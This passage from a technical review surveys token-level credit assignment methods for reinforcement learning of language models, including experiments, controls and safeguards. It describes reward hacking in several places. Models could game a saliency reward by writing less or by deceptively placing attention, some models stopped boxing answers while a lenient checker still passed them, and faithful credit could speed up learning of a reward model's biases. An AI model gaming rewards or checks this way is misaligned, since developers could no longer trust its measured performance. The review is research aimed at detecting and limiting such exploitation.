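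A language model would have to find such changes by choosing words, which is harder than adjusting pixels by tiny amounts, and it wouldn't have the direct calculation that Ghorbani and colleagues used. But training samples many wordings, and if two phrases earn the same score while one receives a larger share of the credit, training can favour that phrase. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with token-level credit.

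A developer can limit the gain by keeping the shares close to uniform. Hu and colleagues use KL regularization to control how far their allocation departs from ordinary GRPO. In the formula given earlier, $\tau$ sets the strength of this limit. If the response's credit is 1, a token whose gradient score is 0.7 higher than another's receives twice as much credit when $\tau = 1$ but only 15% more when $\tau = 5$. A tighter limit also discards more of the useful information in the attribution.

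In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) showed that a network can hide what it relies on. They trained classifiers with a penalty for attending to certain words, such as gendered words in a task about people's occupations. The classifiers learned to put very little attention on those words while still using the information in them. But this training changed the classifiers' own parameters, and a language model can't change the parameters of a frozen reward model.

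Some methods, including AnchorCredit and the variant of Attention Based Credit that uses the language model's attention, take the attribution from the language model itself. Pruthi and colleagues' result is more relevant to these methods because training changes the network that produces the attributions. However, their penalty acted directly on the attention weights, whereas the usual reinforcement learning update treats each token's credit as a fixed number. Any drift towards misleading attention would have to arise indirectly, as a side effect of making highly credited tokens more likely.

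### Rewarding influence itself

A few methods also reward the model for a good attribution. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make a model's written reasoning affect its answer instead of merely accompanying it. It fits a mask over the model's attention to find the reasoning tokens that the answer depends on, uses the result to calculate a saliency reward, and combines this with a reward for correct answers. Because the saliency reward is additional to the original reward, fixing the original reward's total doesn't limit it.

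The simplest way to exploit such a reward is to write less. Suppose the reward is the fraction of reasoning tokens that the answer depends on. If 20 tokens out of 100 matter, deleting 60 that don't raises the fraction from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the model uses its reasoning exactly as before. In a revised version of their paper, Höth and colleagues report that saliency and faithfulness depend strongly on the length of the reasoning. They therefore compare AtManRL with models trained with different length penalties, to see what shorter reasoning could achieve on its own.

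Across three models and four benchmarks, AtManRL beat length penalties by 3.9 to 4.0 percentage points on saliency and 5.7 to 7.7 points on faithfulness, with about the same accuracy as baselines of similar length. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gains.

The test of saliency can also be exploited. It inserts a mistake into the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. A model that notices and corrects the mistake keeps its answer, so it appears not to use its reasoning and scores worse than a model that follows the mistake to a wrong answer. Training for saliency could similarly discourage a model from checking its work by a second method, because the second method makes each step of the first less necessary.

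*Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains models to reason about images. It masks the image to find the tokens whose predictions depend on it, then rewards the model for attending to the image more at those tokens than at others. As a safeguard, only responses with correct answers can earn this reward, so a model can't earn it by attending to the image but answering incorrectly. A model that answers correctly could still increase the difference in attention by attending less to the image at the other tokens.

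## What have training experiments shown about misplaced credit?

A reversal like the one in the two-token example may be rare or mild in practice. Testing this requires training the same model with different credit assignments and comparing the results. A useful comparison needs a control, because a method that changes where credit goes usually changes other things too.

### Attention shares against equal shares

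Chan and colleagues tried three ways of distributing the same reward over a response: all at the end, in equal shares, and in proportion to attention. They trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to give helpful answers. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

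| Task | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Unlike a reward at the end, attention shares spread the reward along the response and give some tokens more than others. The column for equal shares shows the effect of spreading alone. In dialogue, attention shares scored 0.77 higher than a reward at the end and equal shares scored 0.66 higher, so about 86% of the gain came from spreading. On summaries, spreading made no difference, and the small further gain from attention is within the margin of error. Attention clearly mattered only on reviews, where equal shares did worse than a reward at the end and attention shares beat equal shares by 1.72.

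Equal shares differ from uniform credit and can distort the choice between a short ending and a long one, as in the rambling example. This may be why equal shares did badly on reviews, but Chan and colleagues did not look into it.

Spreading the reward across tokens can help because when the whole reward comes at the end, PPO's credit for early tokens depends heavily on a critic that has learned little so far. When Chan and colleagues forced GPT-2 to write longer reviews, up to 160 tokens, training with the reward at the end often reached a good policy and then lost it. Training stayed stable when they divided the reward equally among the tokens, even though an equal split gives no information about which tokens mattered. They did not search extensively for better settings, so training with the reward at the end might also have been stable if well tuned.

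Two results suggest that the gain on reviews came from attention finding the right tokens. Training with shares taken from the language model's own attention did about as well as training with a reward at the end, so uneven shares alone don't explain the gain. The reward also rose steadily with the mixing weight $\beta$, whereas the distortion in the two-token example gets worse as $\beta$ rises. Chan and colleagues did not run a more direct control, which would shuffle the attention shares among the tokens of each response to keep them uneven but break their connection to the text.

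An AI judge compared the dialogue models' answers to AlpacaEval, a standard set of questions. It preferred the model trained with attention shares 69% of the time over the one trained with a reward at the end. The judge did not compare either model with one trained with equal shares. Since equal shares account for most of the reward gain in dialogue, they might also account for most of this preference.

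### When the reward and the judge disagree

Koo and colleagues reused the dialogue models from that experiment and added SHAP and LIME as sources of credit. They trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, and repeated the comparison with smaller models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences. They measured the average reward on test prompts and the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

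| Credit | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF win rate (%) | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – |
| Reward at the end | 5.94 | 48.70 | 4.35 | 57.64 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.40 | 4.42 | 61.40 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 53.95 | 4.46 | 53.81 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.36 | 4.46 | 59.20 |

On HH-RLHF, credit based on attention led to a higher reward than credit based on SHAP, but a lower win rate. Koo and colleagues conclude that credit based on SHAP or LIME avoids over-fitting to the reward model. That would be surprising, because a more faithful attribution should make a reward model's biases easier to learn. But on UltraFeedback, SHAP had the higher reward and the lower win rate, which by the same reasoning would mean that SHAP over-fitted there.

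The comparison is too small to support either conclusion. Koo and colleagues give one result per method, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. For the difference between two independent win rates, the standard error is about 2.5 points, roughly the same size as the 2.55-point gap between attention and SHAP on HH-RLHF. The 7.6-point gap on UltraFeedback is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but two training runs with the same method might also differ by several points. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, the same judge ranked the UltraFeedback models in the opposite order (7.81 for SHAP and 7.28 for attention).

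The UltraFeedback rewards are particularly hard to interpret. Training with the reward at the end raised the average reward only from 4.34 to 4.35, yet the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version 57.64% of the time.

Another of their results shows roughly how much these rewards can vary. An automatic search chose how to mix several sources of credit. On HH-RLHF, a mixture of SHAP and LIME reached a reward of 6.58. When attention was added as a third option, the reward fell to 5.74, even though the search could have given attention no weight. Koo and colleagues think the search, which had 25 trials, was too short. The drop of 0.84 is more than twice the gap of 0.33 between attention and SHAP.

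They also did not run a control with equal shares. Their softmax makes the shares of a long response nearly equal when contributions are small, so the SHAP condition may partly have tested the effect of equal shares.

### Giving the wrong tokens extra credit

If it matters which tokens get credit, deliberately crediting the wrong ones should make training less effective. Khandoga and colleagues tested this on school arithmetic by multiplying each token's credit by a weight between 0.5 and 4. The counterfactual version gave the largest weights to the spans of reasoning that, when masked, most reduced the probability of the model's answer. The inverted version gave the largest weights to the spans that mattered least, and the random version chose each token's weight at random. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

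| Model | Counterfactual | Uniform | Random | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The inverted weights scored between 0.3 and 1.8 points lower than uniform credit, and did worse than random weights on every model. This would be expected if random errors mostly add noise and systematic errors push the model in a consistent direction. The differences are small, though. The counterfactual weights scored about one point higher than uniform credit, and at the end of training this gain was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Ordinary tuning can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy on harder mathematics by 1.9 points just by doubling the learning rate.

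The damage was modest partly because the weights were always positive. In a correct solution, the inverted version still reinforced the decisive calculation, but with an eighth of the weight it gave the least important span. The experiment therefore measures the harm from misplaced emphasis, but not the harm from credit of the wrong sign, which a token can receive from attention shares when a response contains both good and bad parts.

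Khandoga and colleagues' control does not fully support their conclusion that the importance scores capture "genuine causal structure". Chained calculations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important, and longer spans tended to be more important. Inverting the weights therefore also moved credit away from calculations and long spans. A simple rule that gave extra weight to anything resembling an equation, without masking, might have produced the same order. Shuffling the weights among spans of the same type and length would test this.

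The method also failed to help with programming. Its best checkpoint passed 53.7% of the tests, compared with 54.2% for the best checkpoint trained with uniform credit. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that masking one span reveals less in programming because a program's correctness depends on many parts at once. They also note that their span-finding method looks for arithmetic and misses loops and conditions.

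### A random-credit control

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li and colleagues multiplied the credit of selected tokens by 1.5. One version selected the 40% of tokens that received the most attention from later text. Another selected tokens where the attention pattern suggested the start of a new phrase, and a third combined the two. As a control, they gave the extra credit to randomly chosen tokens.

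On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, ordinary GRPO scored 52.6%, extra credit for random tokens scored 55.0%, and the combined version scored 63.1%. So 2.4 points of the 10.5-point gain also appeared when the tokens were chosen at random. On mathematics, random credit stayed within 0.2 points of GRPO on average in all three settings, while the combined version gained 2.1 to 3.8 points. The comparison with random credit is better evidence than a comparison with GRPO alone, because it shows that extra credit has to go to particular tokens to help much.

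The size of the gain is less certain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 39.4% on mathematics. The combined version averaged 43.2% when it selected 40% of tokens, but only 40.2% to 40.7% when it selected 20%, 60% or 80%. Such a sharp peak could easily be partly chance. Selecting all the tokens, which is close to uniform credit with larger updates, gave 39.8%, so larger updates alone don't explain the gain.

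Li and colleagues then gave the extra credit to the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens instead. Average accuracy on mathematics fell to 33.1% with the ranking by later attention, 37.6% with the ranking by phrase starts and 32.5% with the combination. A loss of up to 6.9 points is surprisingly large, because the important tokens kept their ordinary credit and the lowest-ranked ones got only 50% more. Khandoga and colleagues distorted credit far more and lost at most 1.8 points, though with different models and easier problems.

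If the extra credit had only added noise, the result should have resembled the random control. One possible explanation for the difference is the bias described earlier for weights that depend on later text. Tokens received the bonus when attention from later text was low, so in successful responses training may have favoured statements that the rest of the solution never used. This is conjecture, since Li and colleagues don't report how the models' writing changed.

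We can learn little about reward models from even a successful result of this kind, because the attention came from the language model being trained and the reward came from checking answers. Li and colleagues say they don't treat attention maps as unbiased explanations.

### Well-aimed credit can also do harm

Singh and colleagues came closer than any of these methods to the ideal credit, a token's advantage. They cut each solution at five points, let the model finish it several times from each point, and estimated how often it succeeded. Each of the six segments then got credit for the change in the success rate from its start to its end. (Generating the extra continuations is expensive.) They centred these values within each response, scaled them and added them to the GRPO credit:

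$$c_t = A + \alpha\, w_t$$

Here $A$ is the response's ordinary credit, $w_t$ is the value for the token's segment, and $\alpha$ determines how much the segments count.

To check whether this credit pointed in the right direction, the researchers compared its update with a reference gradient, the parameter change that they estimated from separate samples would raise accuracy fastest. They first removed from both everything that reweighting whole responses could achieve, which left only what token-level credit adds. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84. It was about zero for a control that shuffled the credit within each response.

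With $\alpha$ at 1 or below, the trained models' accuracy was within 3 points of what ordinary GRPO achieved. With $\alpha$ at 5, they were 12.4 points less accurate than with GRPO, and less accurate than before training. The direction had not drifted; in one run that Singh and colleagues followed closely, its agreement with the reference stayed at 0.969 or higher while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

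Shuffled credit with the same $\alpha$ lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The two kinds of credit were scaled differently at that setting, but at $\alpha = 4$, where the scaling matched, accuracy was still 7.4 points lower with the well-aimed credit than with the shuffled credit. So a developer who saw only the final accuracies would have picked the shuffled credit as the better attribution.

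Updates from shuffled credit point in different directions at each step and largely cancel out, whereas updates from well-aimed credit add up. By the end of training, the model with heavily weighted credit had a KL divergence from its starting version about 30 times that of the models with low weights. It had also become much less certain about each next token. Singh and colleagues think this is consistent with over-optimizing the credit, where following a gradient too strongly can lower the quantity it is supposed to raise.

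The reference may have shared some of the credit's flaws. Both relied on continuations of limited length, and both concerned randomly sampled answers, whereas the researchers measured accuracy using the model's single most likely answer. An update that agrees with the reference can therefore still be somewhat wrong for improving the measured accuracy.

The same kind of credit did not always do harm. In a second recipe with a learning rate ten times lower, it led GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. Two pilot runs with the model Phi-4 gained 9.3 and 8.0 points, the second with $\alpha$ at 5, though a single run of each can't establish much.

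A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the earlier derivation about baselines. Singh and colleagues used the scores of a fixed process reward model as rewards. In three runs, the language model stopped putting its answers in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for GRPO. Adding a reward for correct answers didn't prevent this. But when they used the same reward model only to compute a baseline from the text so far, accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's. The reward model's errors did no harm in the baseline because they could not favour one next token over another.

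### Why better accuracy doesn't prove an attribution faithful

Picking the attribution that trains the best model is a sensible way to choose a training method, but it can't replace tests of faithfulness because it doesn't show which tokens the reward model relied on. Dividing the reward equally improved dialogue training without identifying any tokens as important. Wu and colleagues trained a more accurate model with P2T after discarding the signs of the influences, even though this should have made the attribution less faithful.

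An attribution can also be faithful without being useful when the answer is wrong. Khandoga and colleagues found that masking a span had slightly more effect, on average, in incorrect solutions than in correct ones. As they point out, a span can be essential to a wrong answer. Their scores may describe quite accurately what the model relied on, but training still needs the checker's verdict to determine whether to reinforce it.

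A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the credit went to the wrong tokens. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, heavily weighted credit produced a bad model even though its direction was right. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, an experiment would have to hold the size and unevenness of the credit fixed and vary only its placement. Shuffling the credit does this at one extreme, but none of these experiments increased attribution error in steps and measured how much each step hurt performance.

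### What answer checkers can't show

The experiments with deliberately wrong credit all used mathematics, puzzles or similar tasks with checkable answers. The reward in these tasks is close to what the developers want, so the results mostly show the effects of attribution errors when the reward is sound. They provide little evidence on whether faithful credit would make a model learn a biased reward model's preferences faster. An answer checker gives no reward for writing "Great question!", and a model that picked up the habit anyway would be just as accurate. Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both trained against learned reward models, but neither group tracked a known bias.

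Singh and colleagues found a flaw in their default checker, which looked for a boxed answer but accepted the last number in the response if there was no box. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers, yet their accuracy under this checker could stay high. The researchers noticed the problem because they also scored the responses with a stricter checker.

Most of these cases occurred with uniform credit, so a model can find such a loophole without token-level credit. But in one comparison, 2 of 24 runs with token-level credit from a learned critic ended with unboxed answers, while none of the runs with uniform credit did. Two runs are too few to show that token-level credit made the loophole easier to find.

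## How can misplaced credit be detected and limited?

A model's final accuracy doesn't show which tokens deserved credit, so a check for misplaced credit has to examine the credit each token received. A developer can run some checks on a few hundred saved responses before training begins, but other checks require a training run.

### Replacing tokens with high and low credit

If credit reflects influence, changing the tokens with the most credit should matter more than changing those with the least. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The method assigns credit to each action, then divides it among the action's tokens. For a good action, a token gets a larger share the more probable it becomes once the model can see what the action led to.

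The test used 500 actions with positive credit and 500 with negative credit. In each action, the quarter of the tokens with the largest shares was replaced with random words of the same part of speech and similar frequency. The agent then continued, and its return was recorded. The same was done with the quarter that had the smallest shares.

Large shares might go to surprising tokens, which tend to matter more anyway. To check this, Ma and colleagues repeated the test twice, once sorting tokens by surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) and once sorting them by share but matching them for surprisal. The table gives the return after replacing the top quarter of tokens minus the return after replacing the bottom quarter, in percentage points.

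| Tokens sorted by | Positive-credit actions | Negative-credit actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit | −13.7 | +7.9 |
| Surprisal | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Share of credit, surprisal matched | −10.2 | +6.1 |

Replacing high-share tokens hurt good actions and improved bad ones more than replacing low-share tokens did, as expected if the shares are accurate. About three quarters of the effect remained after matching for surprisal, so the shares don't just track surprisal. The signal was weak for a single action, though. With surprisal matched, the change in return distinguished high-share from low-share replacements in good actions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues also caution that verbs and object names tend to have both large shares and important functions. The regression on surface features could adjust for several such differences at once.

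With a reward model, the developer can rescore the altered response instead of continuing it. Rescoring takes less compute and tests whether the attribution is faithful, rather than whether it agrees with the advantage.

Another check tests attribution in cases where the tokens that determine the reward are known. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* includes instructions whose checkers read only one part of the response, such as an instruction to end with a given phrase. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed this instruction, the closing phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens and received 39.6% of the attribution. Across all the instructions it followed, the tokens that the checkers read made up 10.1% of the total and received 27.6% of the attribution. That is far better than chance, but most of the attribution still fell on other tokens. A developer could build the same test for a reward model by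 adding a fixed bonus for a chosen phrase and measuring how much of the bonus the attribution method assigns to that phrase.

### Shuffling the credit

One test shuffles a method's credit among the tokens of each response, then compares the result with both the original method and uniform credit. This separates the benefit of placing credit well from the harm of making it uneven. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval for Hu and colleagues and success rates for the other tests, all in percent. For Ma and colleagues, "uniform" means uniform within each action. WebShop simulates online shopping, and ScienceWorld simulates school science tasks.

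| Test | Uniform | Placed by the method | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 37.39 | 49.57 | 32.62 |
| *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, database queries | 71.55 | 73.15 | 71.03 |
| Ma and colleagues, ALFWorld | 92.2 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, WebShop | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| Ma and colleagues, ScienceWorld | 46.8 | 48.9 | 45.6 |

Shuffled credit did worse than uniform credit every time, although some differences were tiny. On ALFWorld, good placement scored 1.7 points higher than shuffling, but this gain only offset the loss from uneven credit. A developer who compared the method only with its shuffled version would have overestimated its benefit.

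Hu and colleagues also tried a version that ignored whether the coming update and the reward model's gradient pointed the same way, and used only the sizes of the two gradients. The win rate fell from 7.00% before reinforcement learning to 1.53%. This systematic error did far more damage than shuffling. They don't explain the collapse, but their formula suggests a cause. Sizes are never negative, so tokens with large gradients get extra credit in good responses and are spared blame in bad ones. Improbable tokens tend to have larger gradients, so training may have pushed the model towards unlikely text.

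If training works better with the assigned credit than with a shuffled version of it, the placement of credit matters. But Singh and colleagues found that even well-placed credit can do harm if a developer weights it too heavily.

### Tracking credit by type of token

During training, a developer can record how much credit each type of token receives. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses rules to sort every token in the vocabulary into one of eight categories, such as reasoning connectives, single-letter variables and formatting, and reports an average weight for each category. These weights correct for changes in the model since it generated the text, but the same sorting rules would work for attributions.

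*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) counts the tokens whose probability shifts most when the prompt gives away information about the outcome. With one of its prompts, "The" and the full stop top the lists of both large increases and large decreases, partly because they are so common. Rates are more informative than these totals. For every 100 full stops with almost no shift, there were about 14 with a large shift, compared with about 4 for commas, so frequency alone doesn't explain the full stop's place on the lists.

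The developer should average each category's credit over good and bad responses together, because positive and negative credit can cancel. Some of that average may be deserved, since good responses may contain more of the category. To isolate the effect of redistribution, the developer can calculate the average under uniform credit for the same responses and subtract it. If the remainder stays positive for a category whose removal has little effect, and the model writes that category more and more often, the model is probably learning a habit from the credit.

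### How repeatable is the reference measurement?

All these checks need some measure of what a token contributed. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) defines a token's counterfactual value as the average reward after forcing the model to write it, minus the average after the model samples an alternative at the same point. If the token's probability is $p$ and its counterfactual value is $\delta$, its advantage is

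$$A = (1-p)\,\delta$$

A digit with a probability of 0.99 and a counterfactual value of 0.5 has an advantage of only 0.005. Low credit for such a token, as for the digits in CAST, isn't necessarily a mistake, even if it fails a replacement test.

Estimates of counterfactual value are noisy because they rely on sampled continuations. If about half of the continuations succeed, sampling four for the token and four for its alternative gives a standard error of 0.35. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 200 continuations for each.

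Replaying a response can also add noise. Researchers usually return to a point in a response by feeding the saved text back into the model, assuming that this restores the model's internal state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows that it doesn't restore the state exactly, because rounding depends on how the computer groups its calculations and which other requests it processes at the same time. A tiny change in probabilities can change one sampled token, and the rest of the continuation then changes too.

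Matteson used school arithmetic problems and chose tokens where the model's two leading candidates were close. He estimated each token's credit three times, with the same random seeds, by comparing continuations from the original token and an alternative. The first two passes resumed from the model's stored internal state, and the third fed the text in again. Across six configurations, feeding the text in again changed the sign of the estimate (positive, zero or negative) for 34% to 49% of tokens, while the exact repeat changed it for 9% to 23%, excluding tokens for which every pass gave zero. Most changes were between zero and a non-zero value, and at most 6.2% were reversals between positive and negative.

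The changes averaged out to about zero, so they should have little effect on an average over many tokens, but they can alter which tokens are listed as critical. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, between 34% and 90% of the tokens on either the re-feeding list or the stored-state list appeared on both. For exact repeats, the overlap was 63% to 96%. This noise can therefore affect an oracle that labels individual tokens as decisive, like the one that favoured replacement tests over gradients.

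The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that round in the same way however the computer groups its work. In a test on 395 tokens, all three passes then gave identical results. Where these routines are unavailable, Matteson recommends resuming from the stored state. In all cases, he recommends repeating the measurement and reporting how often the results differ. A repeatable estimate may still be inaccurate, because a fixed seed reproduces the same few continuations. Rounding differences should affect removal tests on a reward model much less, since these tests involve no sampling that could magnify them.

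### Safeguards and what they leave

| Safeguard | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mix token shares with uniform or terminal reward | The size of attribution errors | A smaller bias in the same direction |
| Fix the total | Reward for adding steps, and drift in the size of updates | Credit on the wrong tokens |
| Let only past text set past rewards | Later text that shifts credit from earlier text | Noise from inaccurate partial scores |
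| Credit sentences or actions | Errors in dividing credit between neighbouring tokens | Errors between sentences or actions |
| Resample from an intermediate point | Reliance on an attribution to set the credit | Sampling noise and a high cost |

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* mixes uniform and attribution-based credit by giving each token the weight $(1-\beta) + \beta\,q_t/\bar q$, where $q_t$ is its attribution and $\bar q$ is the response's average. At $\beta = 0$ the credit is uniform. In the earlier example, two tokens led to success 90% and 80% of the time but had weights of 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights become 0.75 and 1.25 and the average credits become 0.30 and 0.375, so the 80% token still gets more credit. The 90% token gets more only if $\beta$ is below about 0.29.

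The best mixture depends on the task. Among values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the paper found 0.5 best on average for following instructions and 0.25 best for database queries. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, removing the uniform part lowered success by 0.7 to 1.2 points. P2T keeps the step's full score in every token's reward for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues also advise giving P2T's rewards less weight, or raising the weight gradually, when the process reward model is unreliable. This can limit the effect of the reward model's errors, but only because the rest of the credit comes from an answer checker. Mixing two ways of dividing the same reward model's score does not correct its biases.

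Ma and colleagues require an action's token weights to average 1, so that the weights redistribute the action's credit without changing the total. An earlier method they examined lacked this requirement, and for 28% of actions the average was off by more than 10%. Dropping the requirement from their own method changed success by +0.1 points on ALFWorld, −1.3 on WebShop and −1.9 on ScienceWorld. They also average the update within each action first, because otherwise a six-token action would count twice as much as a three-token action with the same credit.

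Errors in RED's partial scores add noise but no bias, because each score depends only on the text so far. *Le Critique* (2026) makes the same point about a critic's baseline. The lack of bias doesn't guarantee good results, though. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, RED's win rate was 13.21%, far below that of uniform credit, and its reward-model score was also lower (6.14 compared with 10.87). They don't explain why, but noisy partial scores are one possibility.

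The protection disappears when a critic's prediction replaces the later reward. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) does this by letting the model write up to 10,000 tokens and scoring the result with a critic, instead of generating a complete response of up to 50,000. This requires less generation, but if the critic overrates some kind of text, the model can learn to write it. Ma and colleagues also credit each action with the change in a critic's estimate. The credits always add up correctly, but their signs agreed with an independent estimate only 84% of the time. If the critic overrates the situation between two actions, the earlier action gains credit and the later one loses the same amount, so the error doesn't show in the total.

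**Crediting larger units.** Most of the gain in Ma and colleagues' experiments came from dividing credit between actions. Removing that step lowered performance by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.2 for removing the division among tokens. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) found that estimating credit for each token instead of each response lowered an agent's average success rate from 54.4% to 50.1%, although it helped slightly on one of four kinds of task. *SHAPE* (2026) credits segments before adjusting the tokens within them, and argues that adjusting a noisy response-level reward token by token amplifies the noise.

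### Resampling from an intermediate point

A reset returns to a point in a finished response and lets the model write new endings from there. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use this for credit as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning as a series of separate thoughts, and the method picks an incorrect response.
2. It chooses one thought in that response and keeps only the text before it.
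3. The model writes four new endings, and an answer checker scores them.
4. Each ending's credit is its reward relative to the other three, divided by their spread. Only the new text receives this credit.
5. Training combines these endings with four ordinary responses to the prompt.

The average reward of the endings estimates $V(s)$ at the reset point, which provides the baseline that GRPO lacks after the first token. All tokens within an ending still receive the same credit.

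One version of the method chooses the reset point at random, while in the other the model chooses it by reading its own response and identifying the first mistake. Random resets did about as well as GRPO. Resets at the model's chosen point gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and 6 of 10 with OLMo-3-7B, and on programming problems they reached the same pass rate two to three times faster. Some benchmark results varied widely between runs. Random resets also have the better baseline, so the gain seems to come mostly from choosing a good place to reset.

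Choosing where to reset is itself a kind of attribution, and the model often got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the model's resets on programming problems came after the first mistake. At least one of the four new endings was correct in 16.3% of those cases, compared with 28.7% when the reset came early enough. But a bad reset mainly wastes samples, whereas a bad attention share can reinforce the wrong token. If all four endings fail, they have equal rewards, so none receives credit.

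### What the extra samples cost

Singh and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of five points in every response, and these continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and their method made 50. Their method led GRPO by 1.5 points at equal numbers of updates, but because it made so few updates per token, it trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens. At equal training time it trailed by only 7.8 points, because generating text in large batches is faster than training on it. With one continuation per point instead of four, it still trailed by 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time.

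Sampling more selectively can reduce the computation needed. Ma and colleagues took four continuations from at most two points per episode and used them to train a critic. Compared with the method they built on, this needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the simulated environment but only 1.25 times the training time. When they gave both methods the same computing time, theirs still scored 1.6 to 3.6 points higher. Doubling the number of restart points added 0.2 points. *FOCUS* (2026) goes further by choosing which intermediate points receive continuations.

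Samanta and colleagues train on the new endings instead of discarding them, and keep the total at about eight responses per prompt. But when Singh and colleagues trained on their continuations, the larger updates took 78% of the training time, and the method scored 5.2 points lower than GRPO given equal time.

### Biases that faithful credit leaves in place

A perfectly faithful attribution would pass the tests above and still reinforce a reward model's biases, such as a bonus for "Great question!" A removal test would confirm that the phrase raised the score, and resampling from the start of the response would confirm that responses with the greeting score higher. Both tests rely on the reward model's scores, so neither can show that those scores are wrong. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* acknowledges that more efficient training also makes a misspecified reward easier to optimize.

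Detecting misplaced credit requires a judgement independent of the training reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's responses every 20 training steps, once with the judge that supplies the reward and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of its scores equally, so it would not cause this divergence. But if both judges prefer long answers, for example, a model that learns to ramble will score higher with both, and the comparison will miss the problem.

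At the end of training, Hu and colleagues' method beat GRPO on both the reward model's score and three outside benchmarks in all four settings, which is reassuring. But the gains were not proportional. With the same Llama reward model, one starting model gained 7.25 points of reward and 2.85 points of AlpacaEval win rate, while another gained 5.12 and 5.47. Hu and colleagues didn't compare versions with equal reward, so we can't tell from the results whether token-level credit led to more exploitation of the reward model than uniform credit would have.

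Developers can use a stress test to check an evaluator for bias without a second judge. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Evaluator Stress Tests alter the model's outputs during training and compare how much the evaluator's score changes when the formatting changes and when meaning is lost. If adding headings changes the score more than deleting an argument does, the developer has to correct or replace the reward model. Redistributing credit within a response can't fix the bias, because the response keeps the same score.
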